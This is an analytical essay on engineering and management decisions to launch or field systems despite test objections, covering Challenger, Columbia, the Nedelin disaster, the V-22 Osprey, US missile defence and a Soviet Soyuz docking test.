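Shuttle reviews had four levels. Thiokol reported to the project managers at Marshall, they reported to Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle programme manager in Houston, and he reported to Jesse Moore, who chaired the final review. On 15 January 1986, that review cleared Challenger without discussion of the O-rings.

On 27 January, high winds forced a one-day delay, and forecasters expected the temperature to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. The forecast alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah when they heard it that afternoon. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told them to prepare a recommendation and said this should be an engineering decision, "not a program management decision". During a first call at 5.45 pm, Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy Shuttle manager, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, and he suggested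 alerting Aldrich. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

The main teleconference began at 8.45 pm, and the Presidential Commission lists 34 participants. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, argued that cold would delay the primary O-ring's seal until it was too late for the secondary to take over. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so, but that the conditions were "away from goodness". Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, supported him.

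Marshall's managers attacked Thiokol's reasoning. A flight at 75°F had also come back with soot behind an O-ring, so they doubted that temperature explained the damage. O-rings had also sealed at 30°F, although in a test rig rather than a real joint. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He later acknowledged he might have said that such a rule could keep NASA from launching until April. Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk in private.

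The private discussion lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad in front of the managers, but stopped when he realised he was not persuading them. Boisjoly tried again with photographs of the soot. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said that they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers present then made the decision among themselves, reasoning that the primary O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not. According to Boisjoly, no engineer ever spoke in favour of launching.

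Just before the break, McDonald asked his colleagues to consider Hardy's point that the secondary O-ring would be in position to seal, and Hardy took this as support for launching. But McDonald spent the break at the launch site urging Mulloy and Reinartz to delay. When Thiokol came back on the line at about 11 pm, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had had his say, and that he accepted management's right to hear an engineer and then decide.

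Half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, and he decided to proceed anyway. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy maintained that the O-rings were a matter for his level of management, because launching broke no rule and required no waiver, and because Thiokol had resolved its concern. Aldrich, Moore, launch director Gene Thomas and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objection. Thomas said that he would not have launched if he had known.

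In the morning, an inspection crew measured about 8°F (-13°C) near the lower end of the right booster but did not report the reading because no launch rule covered surface temperatures. The Presidential Commission later found that the fatal leak came from the joint between that booster's two lowest segments.

### The flights missing from the plot

Both sides had the data to settle whether temperature mattered, but they looked only at the seven flights with damaged field-joint O-rings, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F. When the number of damaged rings is plotted against temperature, these flights form a rough U with no obvious trend. The coldest flight is high on the left, and the right side of the U depends on a single flight at 75°F, which had two damaged rings. Cherry, in *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students at the University of Waterloo, asks whether people would have read the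 plot correctly if that flight had damaged only one.

They left out the flights without damage because they thought these added no information about temperature. But every flight without damage had launched at 66°F or above, and all four flights at 63°F or below had damage. The Presidential Commission counted damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but one flight's boosters sank before anyone could inspect them, so the figure should be three of 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

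The leak test complicates this comparison because all four cold flights came after NASA raised the test pressure, and the higher pressure also caused damage. But among the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, damage occurred on all four cold flights and only two of the 11 warm ones. Chance alone would produce a split like this about once in 90 times, so cold still appears to have had an effect.

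In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) used data from 23 earlier flights to estimate the risk of Challenger's launch. They fitted a curve relating O-ring damage to temperature and estimated how likely the damage was to become a catastrophic leak. At 31°F (-1°C), the joint temperature at launch, they put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 per cent or more. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

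No Shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the estimate for 31°F depends on extending the curve 22 degrees beyond the flight data. Three motors had also fired on the ground at 40 to 49°F with no O-ring damage, although workers had smoothed out the putty before at least one of these tests. Even if the estimate is right, Challenger was more likely than not to survive the launch. If it had, managers could have cited the flight as evidence that cold was harmless, and Boisjoly would have found it harder to object the next time.

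Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had done such an analysis. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes NASA's resistance to calculating risk from probabilities and quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

### Having to prove that it would fail

Lund told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he realised only days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly described the same reversal of the burden of proof. This reversal decided the outcome because Thiokol's data were inconclusive. There had been no flight below 53°F, which would normally have been a reason to wait but now counted in favour of launching.

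The engineers could not have met this standard even with much better data. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the two boosters' six field joints had not failed. Those five held in the cold, so the engineers could not have correctly shown that every cold joint would leak.

Hardy remembered the evening differently and said the discussion resembled many earlier ones about flight readiness. He and Lund may both be right. Marshall's managers were used to questioning contractors hard, which made launches safer when a contractor argued that its hardware was ready. But when they questioned an argument for waiting just as hard, they pushed the contractor towards launching.

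A similar dispute arose the next morning over ice on the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the winged part of the Shuttle), feared that ice might strike the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. Its representative told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this as a caution about a small risk that nobody could measure, and NASA's engineers had calculated that the falling ice would miss the orbiter, so he went ahead. The Presidential Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but thought NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe. The ice played no part in the accident, and NASA's calculation may well have been correct.

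### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

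Engineers disagreed about how likely the Shuttle's main engines were to fail. An independent consultant thought one or two in 100 was reasonable, while engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. Those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, were the most optimistic of the engineers, at 1 in 10,000. NASA's managers were more optimistic still, again saying 1 in 100,000.

Past flights supported the higher estimates. A NASA range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The 24 flights before Challenger's last were too few to settle the argument, because a vehicle with a 1 in 100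 chance of loss on each flight has a 79 per cent chance of surviving all 24. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two orbiters in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Feynman also rejected the claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three because they had eroded only a third of the way to failure. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for any crack. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so erosion was evidence that the engineers did not understand the joint.

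Feynman found the same drift in the rules for the main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. NASA at first required sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine they certified. After some turbine blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, managers made that the limit for all such blades, which left no margin. They also counted only a broken blade as a failure, although the American aviation regulator counted a crack as one. They treated cracks as a matter of maintenance, not flight safety. Feynman acknowledged that this might be right, but doubted that anyone knew how fast the cracks grew.

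### Columbia and the foam

Foam on the Shuttle's fuel tank kept the propellants cold and prevented ice from forming. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the Shuttle, but debris damaged the orbiter on the first flight, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights with usable images. Each time the Shuttle returned safely, technicians repaired the damage, and NASA came to treat foam strikes, like the cracked turbine blades, as a maintenance problem.

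On 7 October 2002, during the launch of Atlantis on mission STS-112, a large piece broke off the left bipod ramp, a foam wedge covering part of a strut between the tank and the orbiter's nose. It hit the ring that attached the left booster to the tank. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", as the programme had done with every earlier bipod foam loss it knew about. That would have required managers to resolve the problem, or justify flying with it, before the next launch. A board chaired by the Shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, decided against this classification and instead asked the tank project to find the cause and propose a repair. The first deadline, 5 December, was later than the planned launch of the next mission, STS-113. Managers then postponed it until after Columbia's flight, STS-107.

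The tank project presented its flight rationale at the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113 on 31 October. It argued that the design of the bipod foam and the method of applying it had not changed for many flights, that experienced workers had applied it, and that no foam damage had endangered a Shuttle in 112 flights. It concluded that the chance of losing foam was the same as before and that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk", and the reviewers accepted this rationale.

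The rationale showed at most that the risk had not changed, and gave no reason to think it was small. A large piece of foam had just come off a tank of the same design, and nobody knew why. The project counted three losses of bipod foam, but the Board later found six up to and including STS-112, two of which nobody had noticed at the time. For about 30 per cent of all missions, darkness or missing pictures made it impossible to tell whether bipod foam had come off. The clean record was also weak evidence of safety. If each foam loss had a one in five chance of destroying the Shuttle, there would still have been about a one in four chance of surviving all six.

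STS-113 launched at night and returned safely, but no images showed whether its tank had lost bipod foam. Columbia launched on 16 January 2003 with the foam unchanged and the loss on STS-112 still unexplained. NASA had never tested what a large piece of foam would do to the panels on the front edge of the wing. When investigators fired a large piece of foam at a panel after the accident, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

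Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's flight, had attended the meeting that declined to classify the foam loss on STS-112 as an anomaly. After learning that foam had hit Columbia, she reviewed the rationale for flying STS-113 and told Dittemore in an email that it "was lousy then and still is". Engineers wanted photographs of Columbia's wing in orbit, which might have shown whether the damage was dangerous, but managers would not request them until the engineers showed that it was.

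NASA was especially reluctant to delay flights because it had committed to a launch date of 19 February 2004 for Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station was billions of dollars over budget, and the White House and Congress were watching whether NASA could keep to its plans. Managers received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the launch date. Columbia's flight was a research mission that did not visit the station, but STS-113 did. If managers had treated the foam loss as an anomaly, they might have had to delay STS-113 and the flights after it.

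### Did managers gamble, follow the rules or give in to pressure?

Some people see these launches as gambles by managers who understood the danger, and for Challenger there is some evidence of this. Managers had approved a waiver for a joint whose failure could kill the crew, and in July 1985 Boisjoly had warned Lund in writing that a field joint might fail with "loss of human life". The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Commission believed that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

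Having reason to know about a danger is very different from knowing about it. Mulloy and Hardy probably believed the secondary O-ring would work. They had repeatedly argued that it would, in front of engineers who could contradict them, and they had nothing to gain from a launch they expected to fail. Thiokol's managers are harder to excuse, since their own specialists had just explained why it might not work. They knew they were accepting a risk, but seem to have had little idea how large it was.

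The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) expecting to find that managers had broken the rules. She concluded that they had largely followed them, and called what happened the normalisation of deviance. Each time the joint did not perform as designed, engineers and managers investigated the anomaly, found a reason to consider it tolerable and recorded it as an acceptable risk. They then judged the next anomaly against this looser standard. Nobody had to hide anything, because waivers and flight rationales were part of the official procedure. Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the launch, testified that one of the charts he used to argue against it also gave the rationale for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

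Vaughan's explanation fits the years of erosion, the turbine blades and the foam well, but it fits less well where people departed from normal practice. The Presidential Commission found that Marshall had not reported launch constraints to Aldrich's level, although NASA's rules required it to. Lund and Boisjoly both said that having to prove the joint unsafe was the opposite of what they were used to. Dittemore's board went against the programme's precedent when it declined to classify the foam loss on STS-112, at a time when following that precedent could have delayed a launch.

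These departures are easier to explain by pressure from above. NASA had chosen Thiokol to build the boosters largely because its bid was the lowest, and in 1986 the agency was trying to work up to 24 flights a year. The Presidential Commission concluded that the flight rate was straining the whole system, but found no evidence for the rumour that the White House had wanted Challenger in orbit before the president's State of the Union address on the evening of the launch. Mulloy's remark about April can be read as impatience with a delay. He explained it as doubt that a vehicle supposed to fly all year could need at least 53°F to launch. The evidence of schedule pressure is stronger for Columbia, because the Board identified a specific date and managers who worried about missing it.

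Even so, no one is known to have ordered Dittemore's board to leave the foam loss unclassified, and the board may not have needed an order. Its members had seen foam fall off for two decades without losing a Shuttle to it. If they thought of foam loss as a repair job, they would have seen no conflict between keeping to the schedule and keeping the crew safe.

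## How do armed forces decide to field weapons that have not passed their tests?

An armed force that decides to field a weapon may be buying hundreds of copies for crews who took no part in the tests, whereas NASA reviewed the Shuttle again before every flight. An armed force also has a reason to hurry that a space agency lacks, because a war could start before the tests are finished, and a faulty weapon might then be better than none. This argument is sometimes right, but commanders and officials have also used it to excuse rushing when there was no military need.

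### A fuelled missile and an anniversary

In 1960, the Soviet Union's only intercontinental missile, the R-7, took more than 20 hours to prepare for launch. Its intended replacement, the R-16 from Mikhail Yangel's design bureau, burned storable propellants, so crews could launch it much faster. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), which follows Boris Chertok's history, puts the original target for the first test launch in July 1961. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Strategic Missile Forces, moved the launch up to before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Revolution.

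Nedelin also chaired the State Commission for the tests. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* lists the commission's 18 members, including Yangel, control system chief designer Boris Konoplev, and Nedelin's subordinate Major-General Konstantin Gerchik, who commanded the test range.

Crews fuelled the first R-16 on its pad on 23 October and found a leak of about 142 to 145 drops a minute, which the technical managers considered acceptable as long as someone contained it. Several membranes kept propellant out of the engines until launch. A control panel was then supposed to burst one in the second stage, but a flaw in its wiring made it burst one in the first stage instead. Soon afterwards, explosive charges on a first-stage engine valve fired without a command, and a unit that distributed electrical current failed.

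The burst membrane let corrosive propellant reach seals that could not withstand it for long. RussianSpaceWeb says the missile could stay fuelled for at most two days, while a Baikonur veteran's account published by KPI, the polytechnic institute in Kyiv, gives 24 hours. If the commission cancelled the launch, the missile would have to go back to the factory for new seals, and preparing a second missile would take at least a month. There was no procedure for draining the first one, though Gerchik later claimed that his team proposed draining it anyway and was refused.

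*The Nedelin Catastrophe*, a forum post by Lorenzo von Matterhorn that retells Chertok's account, names only one person who urged the commission to drain the missile, a department chief at the range called Lieutenant Colonel S. D. Titov. A forum post is weak evidence, but the official casualty list includes a department chief of that name and rank among the injured.

A month's delay would have missed the anniversary by about two weeks but still put the launch some seven months ahead of the original schedule. The commission instead chose to replace the valve charges and the current distributor on the fuelled missile. According to some reports, Nedelin shouted that in a nuclear war there would be no chance to drain a missile. That was true, and a good reason to want a missile that did not need draining, but the country was not under attack on 23 October, and crews could have learned from a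 later launch how the missile would perform in war.

The next day, the commission made the fatal decision to return a switching device to zero half an hour before launch. The device activated the missile's systems in a fixed order, and earlier checks had left it in its post-launch position. According to KPI's account, the members did not consider that crews would already have connected the flight batteries. Earlier steps had also removed the blocks that kept the second-stage engine from starting. At 6.45 pm, as the device moved back towards zero, it sent the command that opened the engine's ignition valve. The engine burned through the first-stage tank directly below, and the missile exploded.

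About 250 people were near the missile. The commission was supposed to watch from a terrace 800 metres away, but when someone announced another delay, Nedelin had himself driven to the pad, and his subordinates followed. He sat on a chair 15 to 20 metres from the missile. Witnesses say he received at least two calls from the Kremlin that day asking when it would fly. Gerchik recalled asking him to move back for safety, and Nedelin refused. His associates saw his presence as dedication, while other veterans thought he distracted the crews. His presence also made the safety rules harder to enforce, because the officers responsible for clearing the pad would have had to make their own commander leave.

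Nedelin and Konoplev died, along with at least two other members of the commission. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette. Two colleagues had joined him, reportedly hoping to talk him into another delay.

Sources still disagree on the number of dead. An official list signed within four days names 74 people killed on the pad and 49 injured. RussianSpaceWeb adds 16 who later died of their injuries and two soldiers whose bodies were found later, for a total of 92. KPI's account also reports a figure of 126 from other sources, and The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150. The figure of 92 is the best supported because most of it comes from a list of names. The 74 dead and 49 injured add up to 123, so the figure of 126 may have started as a count of everyone killed or injured.

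Leonid Brezhnev, who led the inquiry, said that the guilty had already been punished. His commission blamed the control system's design and the managers' overconfidence, and found that resetting the switching device before powering up the missile could have prevented the fire. It recommended repairing the pad within 10 to 15 days and resuming tests in November, a schedule almost as tight as the previous one. The second missile did not arrive until January. By then the commission had a new chairman, who introduced strict personal responsibility, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The missile flew on 2 February 1961, five months ahead of the original date. The launch was a success according to KPI's account but a failure according to the forum post. The armed forces adopted the R-16 that October.

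### How the V-22 got around its tests

The US Navy and Marine Corps moved the V-22 Osprey towards full production over several years without finishing its tests, mostly through official waivers, whereas the R-16 commission made its worst decisions within about a day. The V-22 takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its two large rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. In 2000 the services planned to buy 458 for about $38 billion, most of them for the Marines.

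Any rotorcraft that descends too fast with little forward speed can sink into the air its rotors have disturbed and lose lift, a condition called vortex ring state. A helicopter in this condition usually drops but stays upright. The V-22's rotors are on opposite wingtips, so if one loses lift before the other, the aircraft can roll over with almost no warning.

The programme had planned to test how the aircraft handled in such descents under 103 combinations of speed, weight and descent rate. *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that managers had cut these to 49 to save time and money, and that pilots flew only 33. The 16 they skipped were all at high weights and at speeds between 0 and 80 knots, conditions like those of a loaded assault aircraft approaching a landing zone.

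Before the operational evaluation, in which ordinary military crews test a weapon under realistic conditions, the programme also needed waivers for requirements that the aircraft could not meet. In September 1999, a Navy director approved temporary waivers for 22 deficiencies that the Navy's test team had called major, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Aircraft* (2000). The deficiencies involved reliability, flight in icing conditions, air combat manoeuvres and cargo handling, among other things. GAO counted 21 waiver requests. The waivers postponed the requirements to later tests, most of which would take place after the decision on full production, due in December 2000.

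Some requirements became easier to meet. The distance allowed for a short take-off on land grew from 500 to 3,000 feet. In the revised test plan, amphibious operations were no longer a separate evaluation question, though the aircraft's main purpose was to land Marines from ships.

According to the Inspector General, officials accepted more risk because they might lose their funding if they delayed. GAO found the same incentive across the Pentagon's weapons programmes, where managers have reason to put off hard tests and say little about the results because a failed test makes a programme look like a candidate for cuts. The Navy disputed the Inspector General's finding and said that no major deficiency had been waived, but it agreed to write the plan he wanted for correcting the waived items.

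On 8 April 2000, during the evaluation, a V-22 crashed in Arizona and killed all 19 Marines on board. AP's *Navy Certifies MV-22 Osprey* (2000) reported that investigators found no mechanical flaw and blamed mainly human error. That verdict is only partly fair. The aircraft had entered vortex ring state, and the Navy's evaluation report acknowledged that the pilots' manual did not warn adequately of this danger because testing of fast descents was incomplete. The flight simulator did not reproduce it either. Pilots on two other flights had reported rolls they had not commanded, and nobody yet knew why.

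Running the missing tests might not have saved the 19 Marines. According to the Pentagon's test director, other military rotorcraft had also not been tested under these flight conditions, and their crews relied on general limits on descent. But those limits were based on helicopters. The officials who set the V-22's limits knew that it might enter vortex ring state, but did not expect that to make it roll over.

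### Two verdicts on one aircraft

The Navy announced in October 2000 that the MV-22 was operationally suitable. In its statement *MV-22 Deemed Operationally Effective, Suitable*, NAVAIR, the command that managed the programme, cited 805 flight hours in 522 sorties and claimed that the aircraft had entered its evaluation with fewer deficiencies than any other naval aircraft in history.

On 17 November, Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, agreed that the V-22 was operationally effective, meaning that ordinary crews could carry out its missions with it. But he found it "not operationally suitable" because it broke down too often, needed too much maintenance and was too seldom available. It compared badly on these measures with the CH-46, the ageing helicopter it was meant to replace.

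The US Marine Corps replied that 118 improvements had addressed Coyle's concerns and helped win the endorsement of the Navy's own test commander. These repairs were made after the tests on which Coyle had based his judgment. They may have worked, but the aircraft's poor reliability remained an unresolved failure until crews had flown the improved version long enough to measure how often it broke down.

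Congress created Coyle's office, usually known as DOT&E, in 1983 because it did not trust the services to evaluate their own weapons. The president appoints the director, who answers directly to the Secretary of Defense, not to the officials who buy weapons. The director approves the plans for operational tests of major weapons and writes an annual report. Before a major programme goes into full production, the director must report to the Secretary and the defence committees of Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable.

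The law requires a report, but the Pentagon can buy a weapon even if the director reports that it breaks down too often. A reasonable argument for denying the director a veto is that testers have no special knowledge of how bad the old aircraft is, what else the money could buy or how soon the Marines may have to fight, and the decision to accept an unreliable aircraft depends on all three. A director with a veto would also face the same pressure to approve as everyone else. But an unfavourable report affects the decision only if the decision-makers read it and have a reason to care.

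At a Department of Defense (2000) briefing on 30 November, the spokesman said that Coyle had not personally briefed Defense Secretary William Cohen about the V-22, but that the head of the Marine Corps had kept Cohen fully informed. Cohen was therefore hearing about the aircraft mainly from the service that wanted it. But Coyle's report had also gone to Congress, and reporters were quoting it to the spokesman.

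Lee Buchanan, the Navy official responsible, was due to decide on 7 December whether to approve full production. On 5 December, a spokesman announced at another Department of Defense (2000) briefing that Buchanan had asked for more data and would reschedule the decision. On 11 December, four days after the original decision date, a second V-22 crashed in North Carolina, killing four Marines and bringing the year's death toll from V-22 crashes to 23.

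In the second crash, a hydraulic line burst, and a flaw in the flight-control software turned a manageable failure into a loss of control. Vortex ring state played no part. The investigators of the April crash had noted, as a side issue, how much maintenance the hydraulics needed. Coyle had not predicted this accident, but he had found that the aircraft's parts failed too often, which was the same kind of problem.

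Cohen put off the production decision and appointed an outside panel. GAO told his successor that the aircraft was not ready, and the programme redesigned the engine housings and resumed testing of vortex ring state. By 2004, DOT&E was more confident that engineers understood vortex ring state (DOT&E, 2004). According to DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft* (2005), the office found the aircraft effective and suitable in September 2005, and the Pentagon authorised full production that month. The programme survived the delay of almost five years, which its managers had feared would kill it.

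### The cost of buying early

The V-22s that crashed already belonged to the Marines. The Pentagon had approved low-rate production in April 1997, about two months after the development flight tests began. POGO, a group that monitors government spending, says this decision was based on limited testing of an earlier design. Building or fielding a system while still testing it is called concurrency.

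A little concurrency is hard to avoid. Testers need aircraft built on the real production line, and a factory that stops work between the prototype and the final order loses skilled people. Concurrency also gets the service its weapon years earlier if the tests go well, but if they go badly, the service has to fix the design and every copy it has already bought. GAO warned that the V-22's contracts would leave the government to pay for design changes. The Inspector General found that the programme had no detailed plan showing how much money it would need to correct the waived deficiencies and refit existing aircraft.

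GAO compared this with successful commercial companies, which establish that the technology works, that the design works and that they can build the product at the intended cost before they start production. The comparison is a little unfair to the Pentagon, since a company can drop a product that performs badly, but a military service with worn-out helicopters still needs new ones. GAO is still right on its main point, that skipping a test leaves the fault in place for someone else to find later, when it costs more to repair.

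Concurrency also makes full production harder to refuse. By December 2000, refusing it would have meant closing a working factory and explaining to Congress why the Marines already had aircraft that were not good enough to buy. Each aircraft delivered made the next approval easier without adding to what anyone knew about fast descents.

### A missile defence that went into service first

The United States took concurrency much further with its ground-based defence against intercontinental missiles. A rocket carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where it separates and steers itself into an incoming warhead. On 11 December 2002, a kill vehicle failed to separate from its rocket and missed its target, bringing the record to five hits in eight attempts since 1999. Six days later, President George W. Bush announced that he had ordered the first interceptors to enter service in 2004.

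Even the five hits were less encouraging than they looked, because the tests used a stand-in for the rocket that the Pentagon planned to field, and the crews knew roughly when and where the target would come. Such tests are a sensible way to begin, since engineers need to know whether a kill vehicle can hit anything at all before they make its task harder, but they provide much less evidence of how the system would perform in a surprise attack.

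The Pentagon made no further intercept attempts for two years. In July 2004, crews lowered the first interceptor into its silo in Alaska, although the Pentagon had never tested an interceptor with that rocket against a target. When it did, on 15 December 2004, the target launched but a software fault shut down the interceptor before it left the ground. In February 2005, the interceptor again stayed in its silo because a support arm failed to move out of the way. Neither test showed whether the kill vehicle worked. The fielded version first hit a target in September 2006.

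Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, argued that some defence was better than none, and that the Pentagon could improve the system while it was in service. North Korea was developing long-range missiles, and no other American weapon could stop one on its way to the United States. If an attack came in 2005, an interceptor that worked half the time might save a city, but only if the Pentagon had fielded it before testing was finished. This is a much stronger case for haste than Nedelin had. A weapon in a silo also puts few people at risk until it is launched, unlike a new aircraft carrying Marines.

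The argument needs two further assumptions, one of which is that the partly tested defence has a reasonable chance of working. Commanders can improve the odds by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each has the 5 in 8 chance suggested by the early tests, and they fail independently, four have a 98 per cent chance of at least one hit. But a shared software fault could keep all four in their silos.

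The other assumption is that leaders know how poor the defence is. A president who believes the 98 per cent figure may take risks in a crisis that he would otherwise avoid. Supporters can answer that an enemy does not know the true figure either, and might be deterred by a defence that barely works. Both effects are plausible, and the test record cannot show which is larger.

Fielding the system early did not make it mature quickly. Three consecutive intercept attempts failed between January 2010 and July 2013, two of them with a newer kill vehicle that the Pentagon had begun to deliver before it had intercepted a target. In 2012, GAO reported that the cost of demonstrating this kill vehicle in flight had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. It first hit a target in June 2014. By the end of 2023, interceptors had hit their targets in 12 of 20 attempts, excluding a 2007 test in which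 the target failed. The last four attempts succeeded, so the system has probably improved, although four successes in a row would happen about one time in eight even if the true rate were still 60 per cent.

Under the ordinary rules, the Pentagon would have needed a report on realistic operational tests before committing to full production. The 2002 order reversed that sequence for missile defence. The president set the deployment date first, and the tests had to fit around a system already on alert. DOT&E still assessed the system every year, but its findings could no longer hold up a single production decision.

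### The test office loses half its staff

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff roughly in half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. He argued in a memorandum that much of its work duplicated testing elsewhere in the Pentagon or went beyond what the law required, and that this slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

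The complaint about duplication is partly right, since the services have their own test organisations and a second set of reviewers takes time and money. But on the V-22, the Navy's testers and Coyle's office studied the same evaluation and reached opposite conclusions about suitability. The second review would be redundant without such disagreements, but they are likely to make the reviewers look like an obstacle to the people waiting for the weapon.

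Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the office would no longer be able to oversee testing properly. Some press reports linked the cut to Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned national missile shield, whose testing DOT&E had recently decided to oversee. Hegseth gave only efficiency as the reason in his memorandum, though both explanations could be true.

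The cut did not change the director's legal duties, so a major weapon still needs a report to Congress before full production. But an office with half the people has to examine fewer programmes, or examine each less closely and rely more on what the services tell it. GAO's account of the V-22 depended on someone noticing that pilots had flown 33 of 103 test conditions. A reviewer short of time could easily have thought the descent tests were complete, because the programme had formally removed most of the unflown ones from its plan.

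## What happens to objections from testing staff?

Testing staff who find a fault still have to persuade the people who want to launch. On 15 April 1968, a group of Soviet engineers had about two hours to do this, and their managers publicly rebuked them before anyone knew whether they were right.

### The docking of Kosmos-212 and Kosmos-213

The Soviet Union had launched Kosmos-212, an uncrewed Soyuz, the previous afternoon. Kosmos-213 was to follow and dock with it automatically. A year after Komarov's death, the engineers wanted two uncrewed ships to complete every stage of a mission, from rendezvous to soft landing, before another cosmonaut flew. Two ships had docked in 1967, but careless assembly had kept their electrical connectors from joining, and the self-destruct system later blew up one of them.

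Boris Chertok, Mishin's deputy, recalls that at the control centre in Yevpatoriya, in Crimea, he found the analysts who studied the data from orbit arguing. Lev Zvorykin, one of their leaders, told him that the thrusters controlling the ship's roll had twice shown only a tenth of their designed effect. The analysts suspected the unit that fired the thrusters during rendezvous. If they were right, Kosmos-212 would use up its thruster propellant on the approach and miss the docking. Zvorykin wanted to postpone the second launch by 24 hours, but its rocket was already on the pad, loaded with liquid oxygen.

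Zvorykin telephoned his superiors, Boris Rauschenbach and Viktor Legostayev, who were near Moscow. When the conversation dragged on, Chertok snatched the receiver and demanded a statement authorising the launch, but the two men would not commit themselves. At the launch site, the designer Konstantin Feoktistov thought a delay was unacceptable and complained that Rauschenbach's people were "always skeptical of something".

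Mishin then gave the control centre ten minutes to send a telegram that either confirmed it was ready or forbade the launch and gave reasons. The analysts believed something was wrong but did not yet know what, so neither option matched their view. Pavel Agadzhanov, the head of flight control, polled the review team. Zvorykin and two colleagues, Dubov and Pimenov, refused to approve the launch. Everyone else agreed, and the telegram went out with ten signatures.

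During the countdown, Chertok and Agadzhanov called the technical managers together and publicly rebuked the two leaders of the analysis group, Zvorykin and Kravets. Chertok admits they did it to let off steam.

Forty-seven minutes after Kosmos-213 lifted off, ground stations reported that the two ships had docked. The approach took 14 engine burns, half as many as the previous pair had needed. Chertok writes that Zvorykin's group "would be the guilty ones no matter what", because people would mock them for being too cautious if the docking worked and ask why they had not insisted on a delay if it failed.

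The decision to launch was defensible because neither ship had anyone on board, and the likely result of being wrong was a failed docking and an unguided descent. But the successful docking did not explain why the thrusters had been weak. Two days later, Legostayev asked for thorough retests of all the firing units still on the ground, so at least one person who knew the equipment well still took the anomaly seriously.

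The rebuke did not silence Zvorykin. Later in the flight, when the engine on Kosmos-212 failed to start for a change of orbit, his team took ten minutes to trace the fault to a broken self-checking circuit. This fault was easier to report, because everyone could see that the engine had not started and there was no countdown to stop. Chertok, who tells the story, was also one of the men who had overruled the analysts, and Zvorykin might have told it less cheerfully.

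### Ways to respond to an objection

People who want to launch can answer an objection by running a test or calculation that the objector can check. This is the only response that produces new information about the hardware, but it takes time, and Zvorykin's group had almost none.

Launch commissions can also attach a condition to their approval. Before Soyuz 1, Mishin listed the faults that would stop the second ship from launching, and his list probably saved three cosmonauts. Optimists and doubters can agree on a condition without settling their argument, because they can decide what to do if a solar panel fails to open while still disagreeing about how likely that is.

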